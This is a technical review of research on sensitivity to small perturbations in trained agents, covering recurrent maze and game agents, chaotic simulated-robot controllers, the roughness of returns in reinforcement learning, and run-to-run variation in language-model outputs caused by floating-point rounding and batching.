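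An exponent of −0.004 is barely distinguishable from zero. At that rate, a gap would take about 170 steps to halve. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and Liu give −0.1 to −0.4 as typical of mature loops, and at those rates a gap would halve in two to seven steps. A long measuring window could explain part of the discrepancy. If a gap of 0.01 falls to the rounding limit of single precision, around 0.0000001, and stays there, the average over 1,000 steps is about −0.01 however quickly the gap fell. The speed of recovery therefore has to be measured with the perturbation tests.

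In those tests, Li and colleagues displaced either the agent's physical state or its hidden state after it had settled. In the mazes and most of the games, the hidden state briefly left its loop and then returned. Recovery took much longer in Bossfight and Bigfish, two games in which enemies, projectiles or other fish move independently of the agent. An agent in these games has to keep reacting to new situations, so it has no short sequence of observations and actions to repeat.

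### How repeated episodes produce a loop

Li and colleagues explain the loops with a result about systems that receive periodic input. Once an agent follows the same route on every attempt, it receives the same observations in the same order. If the network also shrinks differences between hidden states, its hidden state synchronises with the repeating observations.

The earlier two-number GRU gives a simple example, because its number $v$ moves halfway towards $\tanh(o_t)$ at every step. If $\tanh(o_t)$ alternates between 0.8 and 0, $v$ settles into alternating between about 0.53 and 0.27 from any starting value, and its distance from this cycle shrinks to a quarter of its size every two steps.

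The general proof works in the same way. Suppose the observations repeat every $T$ steps, and each step multiplies the distance between any two hidden states in some region by at most $q$, where $q$ is less than 1. One full circuit then multiplies the distance by at most $q^T$. A standard theorem, Banach's fixed-point theorem, guarantees that exactly one hidden state $h^*$ in the region returns to itself after a circuit. After $k$ circuits,

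$$\lVert h_{kT}-h^*\rVert \le q^{kT}\,\lVert h_0-h^*\rVert$$

With $q = 0.95$ and a route of 20 steps, each attempt would reduce the distance to at most 36% of its previous value, and five attempts would reduce it to at most about 0.6% of its initial value.

The proof assumes that the observations repeat, so it describes the network and not the closed loop. Li and colleagues checked this assumption directly in the replay experiment described earlier by keeping only the stable loops whose actions matched the recorded route. Most of the stable loops produced the wrong actions. Trained networks had some matching loops and random networks had none, so resetting the agent to the start is not enough to create them.

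The evidence that the network contracts at every step is weaker. Li and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues of a GRU agent's internal dynamics at 50 points along its loop, and all the eigenvalues had negative real parts. But the calculation left out the observations and treated the network as changing continuously. An update that multiplies a deviation by −3 at every step would pass this test even though the deviation triples in size each time, because its eigenvalue in the continuous version is −3 − 1 = −4. The paired runs are more convincing because they use the agent's actual updates.

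The replay experiment also limits what the proof can guarantee, because different starting states settled into many different stable loops when given the same observations. The network therefore can't be contracting everywhere, and a large enough perturbation may move the hidden state into the basin of another loop.

### First encounters and changes of task

The 1,000-step measurements are of agents that have already adapted to a maze or level and are repeating it. In one experiment, maze agents that started with an empty memory usually needed around 250 steps to settle on a good route. When Li and colleagues gave them a hidden state from an agent that had already settled in that maze, the agents needed only about 50.

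A test that gives an agent one attempt at an unfamiliar maze would mostly cover those first 250 steps, and the stability of the final loop is poor evidence of stability during them. The agent can't damp every difference while it explores, because it couldn't learn the maze unless observations, such as which corridor a wall blocks, changed its hidden state and later route. Small accidental differences could plausibly persist or grow during exploration too, although the published exponents don't settle the question. The experiment does show that the memory's initial contents matter, so a tester who forgets to clear it between mazes may get a very different run.

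In *Dynamic Reinforcement Learning for Actors*, Shibata (2025) tracked an exponent of the closed loop while agents were learning. The agents had to visit two places they could not see, in the right order. After 20,000 episodes, Shibata swapped the network's two outputs, so that an attempt to move in one direction usually sent the agent in another. In networks designed to be chaotic, the exponent rose early in training, gradually fell, and rose again after the swap. In a more conventional learner, it stayed close to zero throughout.

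Both kinds of agent changed their weights as they learned, whereas the maze agents adapted through memory alone. Shibata also cleared the memory at the start of every episode, so no loop could form from one episode to the next. But the experiment shows that an exponent depends on both the agent and the environment. The same chaotic network, tested at the same point in training, had a higher exponent in the environment it was learning than in the other one.

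Sensitivity can also rise briefly when an agent switches behaviours. *UF-RNN* (2025) describes recurrent controllers for opening doors and calculates an exponent at each step from the network's predictions. The exponent peaked at branching points in the main design, such as when the robot grasped the doorknob, but stayed low and nearly constant in a simpler version without added noise. It describes the predicted futures rather than the robot's actual path, but it suggests where to look for sensitivity.

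A direct test would be to let a maze agent settle, block its usual route, and start pairs of slightly different copies at that moment. The experimenter could record how far the two copies in each pair diverge during the new search, and whether both end up on the same new route.

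## Trained agents whose behaviour diverges

The agents that settled into loops chose among a few discrete actions in mazes and arcade games. An agent that controls a simulated robot usually sets the force at each joint, which can take any value in a range, so even a tiny change in its choice affects how the robot moves. The exponents measured for such agents were often positive, including for agents with nearly perfect scores.

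### Seven robot control tasks

Young and Pugeault tested agents on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated robots. In Pointmass, the agent moves a point to a target. Cartpole Balance starts with a pole upright on a cart, and Cartpole Swingup starts with the pole hanging down. The walker, a two-legged robot, has to stand, walk or run, and the cheetah has to run on a front leg and a back leg. The simulator is deterministic. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the agent earns at most 1 point per step.

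They trained agents with three algorithms. SAC and TD3 train networks without memory, which choose each action from the current state alone. Dreamer V3 trains a recurrent network to predict how the environment will respond and uses the predictions to improve the policy. Only the Dreamer agents are therefore recurrent. They trained three agents per task with each algorithm, each from a different seed, and the agents from all three algorithms did much better than an agent that took no action.

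Young and Pugeault then displaced the robot by 0.0001 from each of 20 starting states and calculated its exponents over 1,000 steps with Benettin's method. On Pointmass and the two cartpole tasks, the SAC and TD3 agents had negative exponents. This fits the rewards, which are highest when the system stays in one place. The Dreamer agents had small positive exponents of 0.033 per step on Pointmass, 0.025 on Cartpole Balance and 0.015 on Cartpole Swingup.

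On the walker and cheetah tasks, all three algorithms produced positive exponents. Dreamer's were 0.169 for standing, 0.161 for walking, 0.135 for running and 0.034 for the cheetah. The exponents summed to a negative number in each case, so Young and Pugeault classify the motion as chaotic. (Strictly, this applies to the robot's posture and speed, because the distance it has run is not bounded.)

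In one example, a trained SAC agent controlled several copies of the walker that differed only in torso angle, by up to ±0.0005 degrees. Their rewards separated after about 50 steps, and their final totals were clearly different. At an exponent of 0.16, a difference of 0.0005 degrees would grow to about 1.5 degrees in 50 steps.

SAC and TD3 agents have no hidden state, so memory cannot explain why their walkers are chaotic. The body carries the difference from one step to the next, and the policy responds to it. Memory may contribute to Dreamer's positive exponents on the simple tasks, but there are other differences between Dreamer and the other algorithms, including its learned model of the environment and its shorter training of one million steps instead of five million.

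Dreamer also draws part of its internal state at random, but mismatched draws are unlikely to explain exponents this small. With an exponent of 0.033 per step, a gap of 0.0001 grows by only 39% over the ten steps between rescalings, whereas mismatched draws would probably produce a much larger one.

### Why a passive robot looks stable

As a baseline, Young and Pugeault measured an agent that took no action, and its largest exponent was zero on every task. They conclude that the environments are naturally insensitive to small changes and that the trained policies cause the chaos.

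That conclusion holds only for the states a passive robot visits. A walker that applies no force falls over and lies on the floor. A copy that starts a millimetre further forward should also come to rest about a millimetre further forward, which gives an exponent of zero. A trained walker spends its time upright, where a small lean gets worse unless the policy corrects it.

Shah, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Meets Lyapunov*, make this difference explicit with open-loop exponents, which measure how fast a small error would grow along the agent's path if the policy did not react to it. They reward agents for the sum of the positive exponents, so that the agents seek out states where uncorrected errors grow fastest. With this reward alone, agents learned to raise single, double and triple pendulums to about 99% of their full height. A simulated walker trained with this reward and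 one for forward speed ran upright, whereas with the speed reward alone it bounced and scooted along the ground.

The postures that allow a robot to walk are therefore also postures where errors grow quickly unless corrected. A policy can correct these errors completely, as the SAC agents did on the cartpole tasks. The walkers' positive closed-loop exponents mean that their policies let errors keep growing in at least one direction, but not that the policies created the instability from nothing.

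### Other measurements of trained controllers

An earlier study by a different group, *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh and Ravindran, 2022), also found both positive and negative exponents. Ramesh and Ravindran trained agents on seven simulated systems with no friction and no contact between bodies. They measured the exponent from the start of an episode until the agent reached its goal, and averaged it over agents trained in three ways.

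| System | Largest exponent |
|---|---|
| Reacher (a jointed arm) | −0.005 |
| Pendulum | −0.08 |
| Cart with one pole | −0.16 |
| Cart with two poles | 0.32 |
| Acrobot (a two-part pendulum) | 0.43 |
| Three-part acrobot | 0.62 |
| Cart with three poles | 0.81 |

They worked from continuous-time equations, so the sizes of their exponents are not directly comparable with Young and Pugeault's per-step exponents, but the signs are. SAC solved all seven tasks, so positive exponents did not prevent success. But the measurements stop when the agent reaches the goal, so they cover the upward swing and not the balancing that follows, which could be stable.

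In a follow-up, *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) measured SAC and PPO agents on the walker and on a humanoid robot. They used a different version of the simulator, 100 starting states and the derivative-based method instead of displaced copies. All twelve combinations of algorithm and task again had positive average exponents before any attempt to stabilise the agents. The averages for SAC ranged from 0.043 for the standing walker to 0.206 for the running humanoid. The walker result therefore does not depend on one method of measurement, although the same two researchers made both sets of measurements.

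The PPO humanoids had lower exponents than the SAC humanoids, only about 0.01, but they scored between 12 and 84 points out of 1,000, while the SAC humanoids scored between 282 and 937. A robot that falls over and stays down will often have a low exponent, so it is hard to judge how well a robot is controlled from its exponent without also knowing its score.

### Diverging motion and steady scores

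Young and Pugeault also calculated an exponent from the sequence of rewards. It was negative for all three algorithms, including Dreamer, on Pointmass and the cartpole tasks. A Dreamer agent could thus keep the cart and pole moving within a high-reward region without settling. Two copies followed different paths through that region but received increasingly similar rewards.

The reward exponents were also positive on the walker and cheetah tasks, but that alone doesn't mean the total scores differ. If two walkers take the same strides slightly out of time, one may earn 1.0 while the other earns 0.9, and then the reverse, so their totals can be equal even though their rewards differ at every step.

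Young and Pugeault therefore also checked the total reward. They displaced a walking SAC agent's starting state in one fixed direction by many amounts and plotted total reward against displacement size. The total fluctuated sharply, and some tiny displacements led to very poor runs even though the agent did well on average.

Averages can hide these runs. In the follow-up, the walking SAC agents scored 975.7, with a 95% confidence interval of ±1.1 reflecting differences between training seeds. This score is an interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results. If an agent scored 975 in 80 runs but fell over and scored 200 in the other 20, its interquartile mean would be 975, while its ordinary mean would be 820. A highly reproducible interquartile mean can therefore be a poor measure of how often the robot falls.

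A map of the starting states can show where poor runs begin. *Finite Time Lyapunov Exponent Analysis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) follows small patches of starting states under a policy trained with DDPG, a predecessor of TD3, to find boundaries in space beyond which the reward declines. A single average cannot locate these boundaries.

### When the return becomes fractal

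Wang, Herbert and Gao worked out how fast paths must diverge before the return can become erratic. Their theory covers an agent that runs forever, always chooses the same action in the same state, and discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step.

Consider two runs that start a distance $\delta$ apart. After $t$ steps the gap is about $\delta e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the largest exponent, and discounting multiplies its effect on the return by $\gamma^t$. The contribution of step $t$ to the difference in return is therefore roughly proportional to

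$$\delta\, e^{(\lambda+\ln\gamma)\,t}$$

If $\lambda$ is smaller than $-\ln\gamma$, these contributions shrink over time, and the total difference in return is at most proportional to $\delta$. If $\lambda$ is larger, they grow until the gap is as large as the system allows, at around step $T = \ln(1/\delta)/\lambda$. After that, the two runs may have little in common, but discounting limits the value of all remaining rewards to some multiple of $\gamma^T$. Substituting for $T$ gives

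$$|\text{difference in return}| \le C\,\delta^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{-\ln\gamma}{\lambda}$$

where $C$ is a constant. Wang and colleagues prove a bound with the same $\alpha$ for small changes to the policy's weights.

The number $\alpha$ is a smoothness exponent. When it is below 1, a plot of return against a weight can be fractal, with more jagged detail at every magnification and no well-defined slope. Many training algorithms use that slope to update the weights.

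For a discount of 0.99, the threshold $-\ln\gamma$ is about 0.010 per step. An exponent of 0.16, typical of Dreamer's walkers, is far above this threshold and gives $\alpha \approx 0.06$. Halving the bound on the difference in return would then require an initial change about 60,000 times smaller, whereas halving the initial change would be enough if the return were smooth.

An exponent above the threshold allows a fractal return but does not guarantee one. If the reward is the same everywhere, the return is constant however chaotic the path is. The return is as rough as the bound allows only if the reward keeps differing between the diverging runs. Dreamer's cartpole agents, whose rewards converged while their motion diverged, are close to the constant-reward case, so their exponents of 0.015 and 0.025 do not show that their returns are fractal.

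The result also depends on the infinite horizon, because in a finite episode with smooth dynamics the return always has a slope. But at an exponent of 0.16, even a rounding error reaches full size within a 1,000-step episode, so the slope can be far too steep to be useful.

Wang and colleagues tested the theory on policies with random weights, plotting the return as they changed the weights in very small steps. The plot for an inverted pendulum was smooth. For the acrobot, they estimated $\alpha$ at 0.43 with a discount factor of 0.9, and the curve became rougher as they raised the factor to 0.99. A hopping robot's curve was almost straight at 0.8, visibly rough at 0.9 and extremely jagged at 0.99. These plots show how rough the return may be at the start of training. For a trained agent, the fluctuating total reward of Young and Pugeault's walker is better evidence.

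Testers usually sum rewards without discounting them, which corresponds to $\gamma = 1$. The threshold is then zero, so a discount that keeps the return smooth during training does not do the same for the test score.

### Averaging over random variation

Many policies nevertheless learn tasks with chaotic dynamics. One reason is that they add random noise to their actions during training, so the training algorithm works with an average over many nearby paths. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) analyses how this averaging smooths a fractal return. But in a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), the best policy sits on a narrow spike in the return, which too much noise flattens. The designer therefore has to balance these two effects when choosing how much noise to add.

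Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, study agents that learn the whole probability distribution of the return instead of only its average. They measure the difference between two distributions by the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which individual returns must move to turn one distribution into the other. Their main theorem says that for two starting states a distance $d$ apart and the same first action,

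$$W_1 \le \frac{K_R}{1-\gamma K_P}\,d$$

Here $K_R$ limits how fast the reward changes with the state, and $K_P$ limits how fast the distribution of next states changes. With $K_R = 1$, $K_P = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the two distributions of returns can differ by at most about nine times $d$. So nearby starting states can have similar distributions of returns even if one run can't be predicted from another.

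The theorem requires $\gamma K_P$ to be less than 1. Rudd-Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this condition fails in a chaotic system that is deterministic and fully observed, because $K_P$ is then the factor by which a step can stretch the gap between two states. Most of the robot simulations described above are close to this case.

They argue that noise usually makes real systems more favourable, but it does not do so automatically. Two distributions are always at least as far apart as their means. If a step moves two states further apart and then adds the same noise to both, the distance between their means does not change, so $K_P$ is no smaller than it was without the noise. To reduce $K_P$, the noise has to flatten the system's average response, for example by mixing runs that would otherwise go in opposite directions.

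The theorem also doesn't by itself favour learning distributions over learning averages, because if the distributions vary smoothly, so do their averages. Rudd-Jones and colleagues instead claim that training on distributions gives a steadier learning signal. To test this, they compared DQN, which learns average returns, with QRDQN, which learns distributions, using six training seeds per task. QRDQN had little or no consistent advantage in two tasks where the agent could suppress the chaos, and a clearer advantage in two where the agent had to swim through a persistently chaotic current. But PPO, which learned no distribution, did at least as well as both on every task except one and needed about a fifth of the training time. The researchers attribute this to the smoothing effect of its random actions.

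### Training agents to diverge less

Young and Pugeault tried to reduce the chaos by changing how Dreamer trains its policy. Dreamer already uses its learned model to imagine what will happen over the next 15 steps. In their version, it imagines three futures from the same point, and the training penalises the policy for the variance between them:

$$\text{penalty} = \sum_{t}\big[\mathrm{Var}(S_t)+\mathrm{Var}(H_t)\big]$$

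where $S_t$ is the set of predicted physical states and $H_t$ the set of predicted hidden states at step $t$. The results were mixed.

| Task | Exponent, before | Exponent, after | Reward, before | Reward, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 0.033 | −0.028 | 870 | 881 |
| Cartpole Balance | 0.025 | 0.023 | 979 | 971 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 0.015 | 0.024 | 781 | 866 |
| Walker Stand | 0.169 | 0.065 | 973 | 962 |
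| Walker Walk | 0.161 | 0.141 | 949 | 951 |
| Walker Run | 0.135 | 0.111 | 646 | 698 |
| Cheetah Run | 0.034 | 0.028 | 738 | 675 |

The exponent fell on six of the seven tasks but became negative only on Pointmass. Even for the standing walker, which improved most, a gap of 0.0001 would grow to 1 in about 140 steps, compared with 55 before. The cheetah also lost about 9% of its reward. Each figure is an average over three training seeds, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. In his thesis, *Reinforcement learning at the edge of chaos*, Young (2026) describes the penalty as a tuneable trade-off between task performance and predictability.

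The researchers also tested the agents with random noise added to every observation. Under this noise, the penalty improved scores on both cartpole tasks and on Walker Walk and Walker Run, but made little difference on Walker Stand or Cheetah Run. These results don't match the changes in the exponents: Walker Stand's exponent fell the most, yet its scores under noise showed no clear gain, while Cartpole Swingup's scores under noise improved although its exponent rose.

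One possible reason is that the penalty doesn't measure the exponent directly. The imagined futures differ because the model draws random numbers, so their spread reflects the model's uncertainty as well as the growth of small differences. A policy that avoids situations where the model's predictions are uncertain might be more robust to noise without having a lower exponent. No experiment has separated these effects.

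The follow-up study takes a different approach, based on the idea that chaos arises when a reward ignores part of the robot's state. The reward for a walking humanoid, for instance, depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso, so the policy has little reason to control the arms precisely. Young and Pugeault took a trained policy, recorded 128 runs and picked the one with the highest score as a reference. They then continued training with a new reward that depended only on how closely the robot followed this reference. If $d$ is the distance between the next observation and the corresponding point on the reference, the reward is

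$$\hat r = \frac{1}{1+(\kappa d)^2}$$

With their setting for $\kappa$, it falls to one half at a distance of 0.42.

For SAC agents, this reduced the exponents by factors of 8 to 56. The exponent for the walking humanoid fell from 0.192 to 0.003, while its score on the original task rose slightly, from 920 to 940. At the new exponent, a gap of 0.0001 would grow only about 30-fold in a 1,000-step episode. For PPO agents, five of the six exponents fell, by factors of 1.3 to 3.2, and the exponent for the walking walker rose from 0.046 to 0.053. These PPO results are much weaker than the tenfold improvement the paper reports for both algorithms.

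All six SAC exponents were still slightly positive after this training, between 0.003 and 0.011. A stable gait measured over a limited time could produce such values, and the second-largest exponent would help to show whether it did. Five of the six are also below 0.010, the threshold above which the return may be fractal at the discount of 0.99 used to train these agents.

This supports the idea that incomplete rewards contribute to chaos, but two other changes could also have contributed to the result. Besides covering every observed part of the state, the new reward gives the agent one particular path to copy, and the agent receives additional training. Training a second group of agents on the original reward for just as long would show how much the extra training matters. Incomplete rewards cannot be the whole explanation, because SAC and Dreamer agents received the same rewards on Pointmass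 and the cartpole tasks but had exponents of opposite sign.

### Why some agents settle and others diverge

The diverging robots and the settling maze and game agents differ in several ways at once.

| | Agents of Li and colleagues | Agents of Young and Pugeault |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Mazes and arcade games | Simulated robots |
| Actions | A few discrete choices | Continuous forces |
| Memory | Recurrent | Recurrent only for Dreamer |
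| Period measured | After several attempts at the same level | From the start of an episode |
| Return to the start | Whenever the agent reaches the goal | None during the 1,000 steps |
| What the experimenters displaced | Physical or hidden state | Physical state only |

Divergence does not require contact with the ground, since Ramesh and Ravindran found positive exponents in systems without contact. Contact also doesn't always produce a large exponent. Dreamer's running cheetah had almost the same exponent as its Pointmass agent, which has no legs. Contact could still make walkers more sensitive, because a foot that lands slightly early changes the forces on the whole body, but none of these experiments varied contact alone.

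Memory doesn't distinguish the agents that diverged from those that settled either. SAC and TD3 walkers diverged without memory, while the recurrent agents in mazes settled. The training algorithm doesn't distinguish them, since PPO produced both agents that settled in the game Jumper and walkers with positive exponents.

Whether actions are discrete or continuous may matter more. In a maze, a small change in the hidden state that doesn't alter the agent's move leaves the next observation the same, so the change can decay. In a walker, a small change in the hidden state slightly alters the force applied, which alters the body's movement and therefore the next observation. This mechanism is plausible but untested. An experimenter could check it by restricting a walker to a few levels of force and measuring the exponent again.

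The maze agent's return to the start is another likely cause. Once two copies of the agent have both finished the route, the return removes any difference in their positions. A walker that runs for 1,000 steps without interruption has no such correction. The returns are not enough on their own, since untrained networks did not settle, but Li and colleagues did not test whether their trained agents would still settle without them.

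The timing of the measurements is harder to interpret. The maze agents had finished exploring by the time the measurements began, while the walkers had no layout to discover because their task was the same as in training. Exploration therefore can't explain the walkers' positive exponents, although the first steps from an awkward starting posture may be more sensitive than the gait that follows. Calculating separate exponents for the first 100 steps and the later ones would test this.

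Li and colleagues suggest that recurrent agents in continuous control might settle at fixed points or follow chaotic attractors instead of forming loops, but they did not study such tasks. The Dreamer agents are the closest available case. Young and Pugeault displaced only the agents' robots, so their exponents do not show whether a small change that starts in an agent's memory would die out before it affected the robot's movement.

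## Language models that read their own output

A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for every later token. The model is therefore in a closed loop even when it has no environment to act on. As with the walking robots, a small change can alter one output and, through it, everything that follows.

The same prompt often produces different text, even when testers switch off the random draws that usually pick each token.

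### A context that keeps growing

Most language models are transformers, which don't carry a hidden state of fixed size from step to step. Their state is the context, meaning the prompt and all the tokens produced so far. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes the process as

$$y_{n+1} \sim \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z(s_n)}{T}\right), \qquad s_{n+1} = (s_n,\, y_{n+1})$$

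Here $s_n$ is a context of $n$ tokens, and $z$ is a list of logits, or scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the program draws the next token $y_{n+1}$ from them. The probability of token $i$ is proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$, so a low temperature $T$ strongly favours the token with the highest logit. At temperature 0 the program always takes that token, which is called greedy decoding.

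Farid points out that a transformer's context gets longer at every step, so it never returns to an earlier state. Even when the text repeats, only the most recent part of the state repeats. The agents in repeated mazes, by contrast, came back to almost the same hidden state after each circuit.

A transformer processes the context in a stack of layers, often a few dozen. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every token a weighted average of information from itself and the tokens before it, and further operations transform the result. The program usually stores the vectors for earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them. Two runs can therefore differ in these stored vectors while their text is still identical.

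In a transformer, a small numerical difference that hasn't yet changed a token has limited room to grow. A token's vector in layer 10 depends only on vectors from layer 9, which depend only on layer 8, and so on. In a model with 28 layers, the difference has therefore passed through at most 28 layers, however long the text is. It can go through the layers again only by changing a token, which the model then reads as input. In an LSTM or GRU, the hidden state goes through the update rule again at every step, so a difference could be multiplied thousands of times over a long text.

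### Why identical requests get different answers

The initial difference comes from rounding. Many language models calculate in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number above 1 in BF16 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just over half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and it does so again when 0.0027 is added. In FP32, a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits, both orders give the same total.

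Yuan and colleagues suggest that the order of addition varies because many parts of the chip work in parallel and may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), disputes this. Its researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one chip and got exactly the same result every time. The programs that calculate a language model's next token usually fix the order in which the chip's cores combine their results.

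According to Thinking Machines Lab, the order of addition changes mainly because the batch size changes. A server processes requests from several users together. With many requests, each core can work out whole sums. With few, the program may split each sum among several cores to keep them from sitting idle, then add the partial results. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which a user can't see or control. If the server received the same set of requests again, it would give exactly the same answers. Batching is therefore more important on an ordinary server than the other cause Dhage names, the order in which small programs execute.

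Hardware and batch size can also change a model's output. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 settings, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. On the MATH500 set of maths problems, its answers to over 90% of the problems diverged between settings in the 16-bit format BF16, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format FP32.

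Longer answers give a difference more chances to appear. On 30 competition problems, the standard deviation of answer length across the 12 settings averaged about 9,000 tokens for the two reasoning models and 100 to 200 for the two ordinary models. Part of this gap comes from the length limits of 32,768 tokens for the reasoning models and 2,048 for the others.

A rounding difference changes the text only where two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one setting. In another, "have" came first, with 46.65% to 46.64% for "know". Each run then continued from its own version of the sentence.

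Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how far rounding shifts the probabilities themselves. They ran each test prompt 50 times alongside other questions and compared the probabilities up to the first differing token. The logits varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability, but the softmax turns the same variation into a large or small change in probability. If only two tokens compete and their logits differ by $g$, the first has probability

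$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dg} = p(1-p)$$

A shift of 0.1 in $g$ then moves a probability of 50% by about 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 99% by only about 0.1. Fu and colleagues found similar variation in four models, on four kinds of chip, and in versions of one model with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. They infer that some models' text is more stable because fewer of their choices are close or their answers are shorter, rather than because their arithmetic is less noisy.

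Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, whereas Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones. These results don't directly contradict each other, because Fu's group varied the other questions in the batch on a single chip, while Yuan's group compared different numbers of chips. But a tester can't rely on either a large or a small batch to make runs repeatable.

Sampling with a fixed random seed can still produce different text, because the same random draw can select a different token if rounding shifts the probabilities.

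### Batch-invariant computation and its cost

A batch-invariant program adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab identifies three transformer operations that must work this way: matrix multiplication, attention, and normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. The simplest method for normalisation is to have one core add up all the numbers for a token, even if other cores stay idle.

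In matrix multiplication, each GPU core usually calculates one square block of the result. A result with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns contains only 64 blocks of 128 by 128, which is too few to use every core on a large GPU. An ordinary program can split the sums to use the remaining cores, but a batch-invariant program must keep the same order of addition, which makes it slower. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) puts the reported slowdown at about 20% for matrix multiplication. Batch-invariant programs still give different results on different types of chip. The paper proposes ReproFuse, a system that also restricts the kind of arithmetic used so that results match across chip types.

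*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) mentions two other proposed ways to make the calculation deterministic, LLM-42 and CoRun. They use verification and padding to deal with the effects of batching.

The order of addition can still vary in FP32, but each rounding error is much smaller. According to Yuan and colleagues, FP32 takes twice as much memory and time as BF16. They therefore developed LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each one to 32 bits just before using it. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

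### Identical text, then a jump

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made a small change deliberately instead of relying on variation from the server. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers. A word can't change by a tiny amount, so they added a random displacement of length 0.00035 or 0.0004 to the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens inside the model. They then generated text from the original and changed embeddings with greedy decoding, and measured the distance between the two runs' hidden vectors.

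In about 90% of the pairs, the two copies produced identical text at first, while the distance between their vectors stayed small and sometimes shrank. Then they produced different tokens at one step, and the distance jumped and soon reached its upper limit.

The first phase resembles the experiment in which two copies of an LSTM converged while reading the same text. But each transformer copy reads the text it writes, so the copies stop agreeing after a single different choice.

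Jaca and colleagues tried fitting an exponential curve to the growing distance, but it generally fit poorly because the distance grew in jumps. They instead counted the tokens before the first difference. They also used a separate model to turn each sentence of the output into a vector and compared the vectors. The separation then looked more gradual because each vector combined information from many words.

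To see what carried the difference through the first phase, they limited attention to the most recent $w$ tokens.

| Attention window | What happened to the two copies |
|---|---|
| One token | They never diverged |
| Very small | They diverged almost immediately |
| Medium | They never diverged |
| Large | They diverged after a delay |

With a window of one token, the model can't pass information from one position to the next. With a very small window, all the tokens in the window at the start come from the displaced prompt. A medium window includes enough context for the first new tokens to come out the same, and these tokens then push the displaced prompt out of the window. A large window keeps the prompt in view throughout.

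The experiment is good evidence that attention carries the difference forward, but it doesn't show that the difference grows while the text is still identical. Jaca and colleagues describe the difference as accumulating until it is large enough to change a token. A difference of constant size would produce the same pattern if the text eventually reached a point where two tokens were almost equally likely. The distance sometimes shrinks, which fits the second explanation better.

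Within a single pass through the model, a displacement grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last ones. Attention and the feed-forward part of each layer can amplify a difference, while normalisation counteracts this. The layer measurements gave similar results in a second model with 3.8 billion parameters, but the comparisons of generated text used only the first model.

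The displacement was about as small as 16-bit arithmetic allowed. Neighbouring numbers in the model's typical range are about 0.0005 apart, so a much smaller displacement would have been lost in rounding. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether a displacement 100 times smaller would delay the first difference by a fixed number of tokens, as it would in a chaotic system. Repeating the experiment in FP32 would make that test possible.

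### Rounding errors within one pass

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, tested far smaller displacements. They moved the input embedding $x$ a distance $\varepsilon$ in a chosen direction $v$ and calculated how much the final hidden vector $f$ changed in a single pass, without generating any text:

$$D(\varepsilon, v) = \frac{\lVert f(x+\varepsilon v) - f(x)\rVert}{\varepsilon}$$

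With exact arithmetic, $D$ would approach a fixed value as $\varepsilon$ got smaller. In the actual calculation, Islam and colleagues found three ranges.

- In the constant range, the displacement is so small that it disappears in the rounding, and the output stays the same to the last bit. For one prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, calculated in FP32, this range extended to an average of about $10^{-10}$.
- In the chaotic range, the displacement survives but rounding errors dominate. The output changes irregularly, and $D$ can be much larger than the exact derivative.
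- In the signal-dominated range, the displacement is large enough to outweigh the rounding errors, and the output changes roughly as the derivative predicts.

The point where the constant range ended varied only about threefold across 4,096 directions, even though the derivative was as high as 615 in some directions and almost zero in others.

Islam and colleagues also increased the displacement in tiny steps and calculated the change in output per unit of displacement for each step.

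| Model and prompts | Mean change per unit | Median | Largest total change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 8.8 million | 0 | 0.015 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 3.8 million | 0 | 0.0001 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, TruthfulQA | 260,000 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AdvBench | 680,000 | 0 | 0.0003 |

TruthfulQA contains general-knowledge questions, and AdvBench contains harmful requests. The medians are zero because most steps changed nothing. The means are huge because an occasional step caused a small jump, which the calculation divides by a tiny displacement. Even in the first row, the gap between the top two logits averaged 0.535 and never fell below 0.50, so these displacements were far from changing the next token.

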